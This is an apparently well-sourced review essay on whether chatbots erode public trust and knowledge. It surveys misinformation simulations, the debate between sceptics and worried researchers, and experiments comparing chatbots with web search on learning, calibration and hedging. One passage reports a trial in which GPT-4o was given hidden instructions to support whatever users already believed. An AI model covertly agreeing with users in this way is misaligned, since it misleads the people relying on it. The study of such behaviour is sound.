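People who can no longer tell good text from bad may decide to believe less of everything. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, estimate that misinformation makes up about 5% of people's news in the United States and Europe. They define misinformation as news from sources known for regularly sharing fake, deceptive, low-quality or extremely partisan stories. If the other 95 of every 100 items are true, a 10-percentage-point drop in belief in every item loses 9.5 true beliefs and avoids 0.5 false ones. This is worthwhile only if a false belief does more than 19 times as much harm as a true belief does good.

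Acerbi and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who, on average, accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, rates based on earlier experiments. They scored the result by subtracting the misinformation accepted from the reliable news accepted. For every 100 items, 95 reliable and 5 misinformation, the score is 57 minus 1.5, or 55.5. If everyone stopped believing misinformation, the score would rise by 1.5. They report that raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point would have the same effect, although their averages imply that it would take about 1.6 points. This difference doesn't undermine the argument. If acceptance of all news, reliable or not, fell by 10 percentage points, the score would drop by 9, six times the gain from ending all belief in misinformation.

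In another version of the simulation, each piece of misinformation that people accepted made them reject more reliable news. Most of the damage then came from the reliable news they rejected, so if misinformation does lower trust in this way, the loss of trust does more harm than the falsehoods people believe. But even when Acerbi and colleagues made this effect 100 times as strong as the opposite effect, in which reliable news makes people reject misinformation, the simulated people still accepted reliable news more often than misinformation.

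The 5% estimate is open to dispute. Because it counts outlets rather than statements, it misses misleading stories in respected newspapers. It also leaves out personal posts and group chats, and it predates ChatGPT. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, argue that misinformation is not negligible under a reasonably inclusive definition. But the conclusion about general scepticism hardly depends on the estimate. If all beliefs matter equally, a uniform drop in belief does net harm whenever more than half of what people read is true. Even with 30 unreliable articles in every 100, as in the earlier example, a 10-point drop would lose 7 true beliefs to avoid 3 false ones.

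However, one false belief about the dose of a medicine could outweigh dozens of true ones about football. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a piece of reliable information could counter each piece of misinformation, so accepting the truth is worth as much as avoiding the falsehood. That is a fair answer only if the patient sees the correct dose as well as the wrong one.

Readers who doubt selectively lose far fewer reliable articles than readers who doubt everything. A reader who accepted only articles from named, accountable sources would lose 14 of the 70 reliable articles and avoid 27 of the 30 unreliable ones. The practical question is therefore whether machine text leads people to doubt selectively or to doubt everything.

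### Why some researchers think the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, responded to common fears that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader. Most of their replies concern persuasion, and only some are relevant to trust.

On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Misinformation is already free and plentiful, but most people read very little of it, and a small, active group reads most of it. Any more would have to compete for the same attention. This is a good reason to doubt that extra false stories will persuade many more people, but a weaker answer to the lost-cue argument, which applies even if nobody reads a false story, as long as readers know how easily anybody could have produced the article in front of them.

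Simon, Altay and Mercier's reply on quality is more relevant to trust. They argue that most people get their news from a few familiar outlets, so they would rarely see better-made falsehoods, and that people already choose news by source instead of style. They add that AI can also help honest journalists. They calculate that, because reliable news is so much more common, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. On tailored messages, they note that personalised political advertising has small effects and that reaching people still costs money. Both points are about persuasion, and a reader who isn't persuaded by one message may still wonder who wrote the next.

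They set aside the errors that chatbots make in ordinary use, which are the subject of the knowledge claim. They say only that they saw no clear way for such mistakes to spread and become a significant risk to society. They also caution that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Readers in a country with few trustworthy outlets would have less to rely on.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that AI did not cause the chaos some commentators had expected in the 2024 elections, and that older influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more. Mass persuasion is hard with any technology. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which estimated the average effect on people's choice of candidate at zero.

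This is strong evidence against the idea that machine-written text easily swings votes, but it shows much less about trust, because a voter can ignore every fake and still believe less of what she reads afterward. Misinformation also isn't always meant to persuade. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as strategy*, describe its growing use to create uncertainty, which studies of voting choices could easily miss.

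In a separate discussion of trust, Simon and Altay argue that people judge a text or video by its source and by what they already know, and that photo-editing software caused similar alarm without destroying trust in pictures. They expect readers to become more selective and move towards sources they consider authoritative. They also doubt that AI much helps politicians who dismiss real evidence as fake. As of July 2025 they saw little evidence of widespread doubt about all information, though they accepted that distrust of new information online might rise. This fits the earlier table, in which a known newspaper keeps nearly all of its readers' confidence while an unknown writer loses half.

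But sources that readers consider authoritative don't always answer for their mistakes. Simon and Altay themselves mention the personal bonds that young people form with creators on TikTok and Twitch. If 40% of unreliable articles came from a familiar name, instead of 10%, the probability that an article with such a name is reliable would fall from 95% to 82%. They also say AI products could weaken news organisations financially, though nobody had shown this when they wrote. If the share of reliable articles from accountable sources fell from 80% to 40%, a name would still be a good sign of reliability, but only 31 articles in every 100 would carry one, down from 59.

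Both papers caution that exaggerated warnings may lower trust in accurate news. Someone who wrongly believes that unreliable articles have tripled will put the chance that an article is reliable at 44% when it is really 70%. Public discussion of AI could therefore cause the fall in trust that the 2021 paper warned of, even if the amount of false text never changed. The sceptics take such a fall seriously. PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research* quotes Altay as saying that people often "fail to trust reliable sources enough". His disagreement with those who are worried is mainly about what causes the distrust.

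### Symptom or cause

That disagreement led to an exchange in *American Psychologist*. Ecker and colleagues had argued that misinformation affects important beliefs and behaviour. In *Misinformation is a symptom*, Altay and Mercier (2026) agreed that it shapes the form of a false belief, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism, but denied that it is the cause of behaviour such as refusing a vaccine. In their view, polarisation and widespread mistrust make false stories appealing and also explain the behaviour that others blame on the stories.

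Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) replied in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that social problems make people more likely to believe misinformation, and that misinformation makes those problems worse. They added that misinformation's total effect includes indirect effects as well as direct ones.

Suppose a scandal lowers trust in newspapers by 10 points, and each lost point leads people to read enough false stories to lower trust by another fifth of a point. Trust then falls by 2 points in the second round and 0.4 in the third, and the total loss approaches 12.5 points. If misinformation were only a symptom of low trust, the total would stay at 10. If each lost point lowered trust by another half point, it would approach 20. The reply by Tay and colleagues is more convincing as a description because it allows for the symptom account as a special case, but it doesn't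 establish how strong the feedback is.

The symptom account also fits chatbots less well than it fits conspiracy websites. People who distrust doctors may seek out a website that attacks vaccines, but the resident who asked a chatbot whether her tap water was safe wasn't looking for a false story, and mistrust didn't cause her mistake. Low demand for misinformation therefore doesn't protect her. Whether she then loses trust in shared information depends on what she discovers later and whom she blames for it.

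If a survey shows that people who use chatbots often have less trust in newspapers, the chatbots may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted newspapers may have turned to chatbots. Researchers need experiments, or repeated interviews with the same people, to tell these explanations apart.

### Making AI sources deserve trust

Trust in AI sources would do less harm if the sources deserved it and readers could tell. Marchal and colleagues say that an AI system people rely on for knowledge should be competent, make claims that people can challenge, and be honest about the limits of its knowledge.

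To ensure competence, they propose agreeing on standards for each field before systems are widely used. Tests would check whether a system can separate established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and whether it stays current as facts change. When a system is updated with the name of a new pope, for example, its answers about the Church's views should also change where those views depend on him. To make its claims open to challenge, a system should give its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources and state what would overturn its conclusion. This is hard at present because a model's written account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

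Readers also need a way to recognise a system with these qualities. Existing watermarks mainly show that AI produced a text, which says little about whether it is true. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to carry secure digital credentials that could identify their owner and the version of the model, along with signed records of who created a text and with what tools. Such a record could help readers judge a text, much as a newspaper's name does. But it proves only where a statement came from, and a name is a useful cue only if its owner has something to lose. Marchal and colleagues also propose public logs of retractions and a way to get errors corrected, which may therefore matter as much as the signatures.

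They also suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural texts that people have checked and that libraries, universities and similar bodies maintain. These would help with false agreement, since a reader who finds three matching articles could compare them with a source that machines hadn't rewritten.

These measures all have drawbacks. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which users ignored complex explanations or trusted a system too much simply because it gave one. Users may find an answer that adds minority views pedantic. Records of authorship could help governments or companies watch people, and could hurt honest writers who need to stay anonymous. In the earlier example, an article from an unknown source is reliable with probability 34% once models have spread. If 95% of reliable articles carried an accountable name, instead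 of 80%, that probability would drop to 11%, and a truthful anonymous whistleblower would find it harder to be believed.

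## Experiments on what people learn from chatbots

In randomised experiments on learning, researchers assign some people to use a chatbot and others to use a search engine, an official guide or nothing, then give everyone the same test. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the results comes from the source people used rather than from the kind of people who choose chatbots.

### Belief in true and false statements

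The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran some of the largest trials. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) recruited a total of 2,858 UK residents for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of these subjects, picked at random, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Afterwards they rated all the statements again.

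Compared with the two subjects they hadn't researched, people believed true statements more and false ones less on the subjects they had, so they became more discerning and not just more sceptical. Doing research improved discernment by 0.26 in the units of the researchers' statistical model. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that improvement by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The pattern was the same for all three families of language model. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

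The interval is wider than the headline of equal learning suggests. Chatbot users could have gained anywhere from about a third less than searchers to about 50% more. But the interval is inconsistent with the worst version of the knowledge claim, that people know less after using a chatbot than before, at least on these four subjects.

In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o hidden instructions. One version told it to argue for a randomly chosen view, and another told it to support whatever the user already believed. Neither changed people's belief in true and false statements any differently than ordinary GPT-4o did. This is surprising, since a chatbot that agrees with a misinformed user ought to leave the misinformation in place. Perhaps GPT-4o gave people who asked about facts much the same facts whatever its instructions, but the trial can't confirm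 that.

The same researchers also asked people how far they agreed with statements of trust or distrust in institutions, experts, the media and technology. Researching a subject made no clear difference to the answers, and chatbot users and searchers changed by similar amounts. This is slight evidence against the claim that language models erode trust. But a session of about 20 minutes is a weak test of an effect that is supposed to happen slowly, and the trial gave participants no reason to doubt what they read elsewhere.

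In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative American survey experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety, in which they assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. On both subjects, ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from Google users in either respect. Some evidence suggested that people who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material better than those who used Google.

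A chatbot can help people answer questions about a document that is hard to read. California sends voters an official guide to the measures on the ballot, which ran to 144 pages in 2024. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to build a chatbot that drew its answers from the guide. They assigned 1,463 Californian voters to use either the chatbot or a web version of the guide to answer questions about one measure, on the minimum wage, rent control or sentences for theft and drug crimes. The two groups did equally well on questions whose answers were near the start of the guide. On questions that required reading further in, the chatbot group's accuracy was 18% higher and they took 10% less time.

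The chatbot group was also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer, which is the opposite of what many people expect from fluent machine text. But Ash and colleagues tested a chatbot in close to ideal conditions, with an official document to draw on and a narrow range of questions. A general chatbot asked about an obscure local measure would have much less information to use.

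Part of the benefit may come from clear writing. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, had people read a short account of a historical event and then tested their recall. In the first experiment, 193 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919, either in a post by experts at the University of Washington or in a summary by GPT-4o. In the second, about 1,900 people read GPT-4o summaries or Wikipedia text about either the strike or student protests that began in 1968. In both experiments, readers of the AI summaries remembered more, whether or not they knew that a machine had written the text, and even when the researchers had given the summary a liberal or conservative slant.

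These results provide little evidence about the accuracy of chatbots. In the first experiment, Karell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five test questions with their answers and told it to include what a reader would need to answer them. This was meant to prevent hallucinations, so that both texts contained the same basic facts. The experiment shows that people retain more from a clear text than from a less clear one when both are accurate. Readers would presumably retain errors just as well if they were clearly written.

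### Depth of understanding

In other experiments, people had to use what they had learned, and the chatbot groups did worse. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) argue that deep knowledge comes from the work of finding sources and fitting them together, which a summary saves readers from doing. They tested this idea in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People used either a language model or ordinary Google links to learn about a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, leading a healthier life or coping with a financial scam, and then wrote advice for somebody else.

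According to the press summary in Price (2025), *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*, the language-model group spent less time with their results and reported shallower knowledge, even when the underlying facts were identical. They put less effort into the advice they wrote, which was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like other people's advice. In one experiment, 1,501 people who did not know how the writers had learned rated the language-model group's advice as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

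Melumad and Yun's measure of depth is partly subjective, because people rated their own knowledge. Someone who has spent half an hour clicking through websites may feel more knowledgeable without being so. The ratings of the advice are better evidence, because the raters had no such feeling to influence them. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes a test in which people who used a version of ChatGPT with web links still reported shallower knowledge.

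*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) supports the same conclusion under more natural conditions. Participants spent eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning. Every morning the researchers set a topic, such as eating healthily while travelling, and participants spent at least ten minutes on it with either ChatGPT or Google. The Google group added a code to each query to switch off Google's AI answers. Everyone kept a diary of how they searched, and at the end they took a test at three levels: remembering facts, judging material such as food labels and meal plans, and creating a three-day meal plan.

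The ChatGPT group learned less on average, especially in critical learning, the level that required judgment. The diaries suggest three reasons. ChatGPT tended to supply finished products, such as a complete meal plan, when the principles behind them might have helped learners more. Participants also let ChatGPT select much of the information and felt less in control as a result. Finally, the chat format may have led them to ask narrower questions, so they saw less of the subject.

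Spending less time can't fully explain this result, since both groups had to spend at least ten minutes a day. But the study covers only one topic, and the researchers wrote parts of the test and the marking scheme. Many people also want a ready-made plan from a chatbot, and following a good one may improve their diet more than being able to explain why another plan is bad.

### Why the results differ

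The experiments disagree much less once they are sorted by what they tested.

| Experiment | Compared with | Tested on | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Internet search | Belief in true and false political statements | No detectable difference |
| Taylor and Richey | Google, or no help | Learning about crime rates and vaccine safety | Similar to Google, better than no help |
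| Ash and colleagues | Official voter guide | Questions about a ballot measure | Better on detailed questions |
| Karell and colleagues | Expert post, or Wikipedia | Recall of a historical event | Better |
| Melumad and Yun | Google links | Self-rated depth and written advice | Worse |
| Mittal and colleagues | Google without AI answers | Facts, judgment and a meal plan | Worse, mainly on judgment |

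Suppose two people want to grow tomatoes. One reads a chatbot's summary, which says that tomatoes need six hours of sun, regular watering and planting after the last frost. The other finds the same three facts on four websites, along with one gardener's account of losing a crop to blight and two others disagreeing about pruning. Both would do equally well on a test of single facts, such as how much sun a tomato needs. But the second person has more to draw on when advising a friend with a shady balcony, so a test of the advice they give would show a difference.

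The tasks also differed. In the political trials, researchers told people what to find out, while learners in the gardening and nutrition experiments had to work out what was worth knowing, and a chatbot makes much of that choice for them. This would explain why chatbots did about as well as search for people who had a definite question and worse for people who didn't yet know what to ask. Melumad similarly recommends chatbots for quick facts but not for deep knowledge.

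Motivation may matter as much as the tool. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that Melumad and Yun's participants got the same reward however good their advice was. They therefore had little reason to keep reading after a summary. Ash and colleagues' voters, by contrast, looked into something they had said mattered to their vote. Those with the chatbot spent 80% longer on it than those with the guide and were 73% more likely to go on to read about other measures. An easier source can therefore lead people to learn more if they care about the answer.

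How much users reason during a conversation also seems to matter. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) studied 397 political conversations that 152 people in the United States and India had with a chatbot built on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The researchers told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not to give away the answers to the test questions. Richer explanations went with larger gains in knowledge only where users were themselves reasoning, which the researchers judged from words expressing insight, causes or doubt. But confidence rose with the amount of explanation even after allowing for users' own insight, so people could become more confident without having thought much. All the participants used the chatbot and the researchers didn't assign anyone to think harder, so people who reason more in writing may simply learn more from anything.

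Teaching studies are more favourable to language models than either of the comparisons with Google on depth. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, which generally found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, with important caveats. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 randomised trials of personalised learning aids, with 955 students, and finds an average knowledge gain of 0.53 s.d. But the trials varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.81 s.d. to a gain of 1.88 s.d., and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Students also have teachers, a syllabus and an exam to help them notice what they've missed, which someone reading about nutrition at home does not.

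### When the model knows and the user doesn't

A medical experiment shows that people may not get the right answer from a model even when it can produce that answer on its own. Bean and colleagues, in *Nature Medicine* (2026), gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios about someone with symptoms and asked them to name a likely condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, compared with about 47% for the control group. They were also no better than the control group at choosing what kind of care to seek.

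The model had the relevant knowledge, but it didn't reach the user. A patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to take seriously, and either step can go wrong even if the model writes nothing false. The steep rise in models' scores on factual tests is therefore limited evidence of how well they inform users. A benchmark question includes all the relevant details, which an ill person at home may be unable to provide.

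Chatbot users were worse at naming conditions than people who chose their own sources, which supports the claim that language models leave users less well informed. The result also suggests that when a model becomes more accurate, its users can benefit by much less than the improvement in accuracy. The political trials partly avoided this problem by telling people which subjects to research. Researchers need experiments with planted errors to test whether users notice wrong answers.

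### What remains after a week

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes. Ash and colleagues retested their participants a week later, without access to the chatbot or the guide, and found no difference between the groups in quiz scores or in the quality of people's reasons for how they meant to vote. Both groups could use their source during that week. Those who opened the chatbot more often scored higher on the quiz, while those who opened the guide more often wrote better explanations. This pattern fits the distinction between facts and depth rather well, but it is only suggestive because people chose how often to use each source.

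Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested whether people learn to spot falsehoods for themselves. They showed participants in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. One group got no correction, a second got links to sources and a third got a written explanation. The fourth talked to a fact-checking chatbot, also built on Llama 3.1. The chatbot asked them step by step whether the caption matched the picture, who had published it and what the evidence showed, and then gave its verdict. The main analysis included about 2,200 people.

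Immediately after the corrections, only the chatbot group judged the items measurably better than the uncorrected group, and the gain was very small (0.097 s.d.). All three kinds of correction made people slightly less willing to share false claims, by about 0.12 s.d. A week later, the researchers tested people again without help. The chatbot group's score had fallen by 0.10 on a five-point scale relative to the uncorrected group, while the scores of the links and explanation groups had hardly changed.

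Jaidka and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people engaged with the chatbot but gained no lasting skill, because it did the checking and they accepted its answers instead of learning the procedure. The evidence for a decline is weak, since a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time if nothing had changed. The initial gain was only about 0.07 on the same scale, so the group probably ended up roughly where it would have been without the chatbot.

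The researchers emphasize separate declines in India and Singapore, but the declines followed different patterns. In India people did worse on both new images and ones they had already discussed, while in Singapore they did worse only on the ones they had discussed. A formal test found no sign that the effects differed between countries. The measure is also flawed because it averages people's accuracy over the items they saw, which the paper describes as six pieces of misinformation, so a person who merely became more doubtful would also score better.

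The safer conclusion is that one conversation didn't leave people better at judging claims on their own. Two other studies that Jaidka and colleagues cite are consistent with this. In one, with 894 people in the United States and India, those who got political information through a chatbot felt they had learned more than people who read the same content as a list, but were worse at telling true from false. In the other, people discussed news stories with an AI system over a month. They judged stories more accurately while they had it, but four weeks later, without it, they did worse than at the start. Only 67 people completed that study, so it is weak evidence.

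Older kinds of correction don't reliably last either. Jaidka and colleagues cite fact-checks in four countries whose benefits researchers could still detect after two weeks, and others on COVID-19 whose benefits disappeared within weeks. Fading is therefore a poor argument against chatbots in particular, unless people end up knowing less than when they began. That possibility deserves a larger trial.

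### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held, and that the reduction was still present two months later. The same researchers investigated why in *Just the Facts* (2026), which reports two further experiments with 2,193 American adults.

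Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue against the theory (GPT-4 in the first experiment, GPT-5.2 in the second) and rated the statement again.

In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on average, from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers then removed possible causes one by one. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, and when they roughly halved the length of the AI's replies. It also persisted when they told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them. The effect shrank to 3.8 points when they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned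 argument, and the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead.

In the second experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8 points, so a dialogue isn't necessary for most of the effect. Nearly a quarter of those who began on the "true" side of the scale finished on the "false" side. The average participant still leaned towards the theory afterwards, with a belief score of about 66.

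Deference to machines doesn't seem to explain much of this. People who trusted AI more did change their minds more, but those with well below average trust still moved about 11 points more than the control group. Costello and colleagues also cite a study in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much. The AI did have relevant evidence on whichever of the many theories a participant named, and few human debunkers could match that range.

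The experiments have limits. The first could detect only differences of about six or seven points between versions, more than half the standard effect, so friendliness or length could still have smaller effects. The researchers also removed everything they counted as "facts" together, including specific claims, named sources and logical argument.

These effects last for months, whereas the benefits of the fact-checking chatbot had gone within a week, but the studies measured different outcomes. Costello and colleagues measured one belief that people had thought about and defended, and supplied evidence that addressed each person's own reasons for it. Jaidka and colleagues measured whether people could judge photographs without help. A person can remember the evidence that the moon landings were real without getting better at checking other claims.

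These results count against a simple version of the claim that language models leave users less well informed, since one left many people better informed about something they cared about. But the researchers had told the model which side to argue. A model answering an ordinary user's leading question has no such instruction, and people who can't check evidence are persuaded by it whether or not it is true. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), whose study in *Science* is the subject of beSpacific's *Study*, found that the more persuasive models were also less accurate, so a model's ability to change minds isn't a sign that it leaves people better informed.

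### What short experiments with paid participants can show

Because these studies assigned participants at random, they are the best available evidence on cause and effect. Together they show that people who spend 20 minutes asking a mainstream chatbot about a well-known political issue don't typically come away misinformed. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute concludes that common fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", which is fair for that kind of use.

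The argument that Weidinger and colleagues made in 2021 is harder to test in this way because it concerns rare errors. If a chatbot lowered its users' scores by one percentage point on a quiz with a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. That is more than Luettgau and colleagues recruited for all their groups combined. Errors are also most likely on obscure subjects, but researchers mostly chose subjects with plenty of reliable text, such as immigration and vaccines. Finally, average scores don't show how harmful an error is, so a trial in which 99 people learned something useful and one learned a dangerous dose of a medicine would look like a success.

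Participants paid a flat fee may put in less effort than they would for a sick child or a house purchase, so these experiments could exaggerate how shallowly people learn from summaries. Asking everyone to look something up also hides two changes in how people seek information outside an experiment. Some people ask a chatbot questions they would never have taken to a search engine, and they may gain the most. Others stop reading sources they used to read with care.

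The comparisons are also going out of date. Most of these experiments used models from 2024, and current ones make far fewer factual errors, so the results on single facts would probably be at least as good today. The findings on depth are less likely to improve with accuracy, because Melumad and Yun found shallower knowledge even when the facts were the same. Search without AI answers has also become harder to find. Mittal and colleagues had to ask their Google group to switch off the AI answers by hand for every query, which few people do at home. As a result, many users now choose between reading an AI summary in a chatbot and reading one in a search engine.

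The longest of these studies followed people for only a month or two. That is far too short to test the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which good personal advice leads people to study less and the stock of public knowledge slowly shrinks. To test it, researchers would have to give whole classes, workplaces or towns access to chatbots at different times, and measure over several years what their members know and what they write down for others to use.

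## Experiments on how people judge fluent and confident answers

Other researchers have tested what happens when a chatbot is wrong by showing people wrong answers and counting how many accepted them. The argument about rare errors largely depends on whether users can tell good answers from bad ones, which these experiments test.

### Perceived and actual accuracy

When a language model picks an answer, it assigns a probability to it. Users don't normally see this number, but it is a fair guide to whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with people's estimates. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 answers, with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice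 exam questions, and from GPT-4o mini for trivia questions.

The researchers scored the estimates for calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If people give a group of answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are, the gap for that group is 0.30. Discrimination is the probability that a right answer gets a higher estimate than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

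| | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People mostly overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions exaggerates this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions evenly across the models' levels of confidence, which overrepresented hard questions. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 63% of the questions in the experiment, but 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions the researchers sampled from. Someone who expected it to be right 85% of the time would have been correct about trivia in general but overconfident in the experiment.

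The discrimination scores are more worrying because general optimism doesn't affect them. They depend only on the order of a person's estimates, and people ranked right answers above wrong ones barely more often than chance. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34, while some people saw only a nine-word statement of the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, including wrong ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

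The explanations also varied in tone, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and people responded strongly to this. To estimate the effect of matching tone to the model's internal probability, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two matched. Discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 for the three models, and calibration error fell, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more cautious. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between tones that worked best on the same data.

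Matching the tone to the probability didn't make people's final answers more accurate, however, because when they doubted an answer they had only their own knowledge to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

### When a search tool is wrong

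In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) let people look for more information. They asked 90 Americans to choose five times between two cars for a delivery business by comparing cargo space with length. Some participants had an ordinary search engine, and others had a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose.

People with the GPT-3.5 tool took 1.6 minutes per choice on average, compared with 3.4 minutes for those with the search engine. On the first four choices, the tool's users were right 95% of the time and the search engine users 92%, a difference that could easily be chance. The fifth choice involved a Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 often gave this car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task was about the space with the seats folded down. Only 47% of the tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search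 engine users.

Of the 51 people with the tool, 27 got a wrong answer from it. None of them tried asking again, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got accurate information and chose the right one. Afterwards, the tool's users and the search engine users rated their results as equally reliable, but the tool's users enjoyed the experience far more.

If these averages are accurate, the tool's users would make more correct choices overall as long as fewer than about 6% of choices were like the fifth. But if their small advantage on the routine choices was due to chance, even a few choices like the fifth would leave them worse off, apart from the time saved.

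In a second experiment, all 120 people used a tool built on GPT-3. For some of them, it highlighted in red any measurement to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult choice, 26% of people were right without highlighting and 53% were right with it. When the tool also marked more probable measurements in green, 58% were right. Accuracy on the easy choices was high in all three groups.

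In this experiment, the colours made people check selectively. Among those who saw them and began by asking for a full comparison, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question on the difficult choice, compared with 5 of 24 on the easy one before it. But Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the difficult choice, so low probability and error nearly always coincided. Highlighting in a real product would miss more errors and raise more false alarms.

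People can also be confident in their mistakes without reading a model's prose. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanation or both. Their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong, and it was higher with the retrieved passages than with the explanations alone.

### Putting doubt into words

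Chatbots can express doubt in ordinary language instead of colours, but small changes in wording affect how often people rely on their answers. In the trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time. They relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time, although these two phrases mean almost the same thing.

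Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested expressions of uncertainty on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For one group, half the AI answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

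| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

The effects of the impersonal hedges could be due to chance, but first-person hedges clearly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Because half the AI answers were right, we can also use the averages to estimate roughly how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Without hedges, people accepted about 95% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones, a difference of 28 points. With first-person hedges, they accepted about 98% and 52%, a difference of 46 points. These figures are approximate because the averages come from a statistical model, but an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues also suggests that the gain came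 from accepting fewer wrong answers.

The hedges probably helped by making people more careful in general, since hedges placed at random shouldn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. People who saw first-person hedges were right about as often on the unhedged answers (73.6%) as on the hedged ones (75.7%), and they reported searching the internet themselves more often when an answer was hedged.

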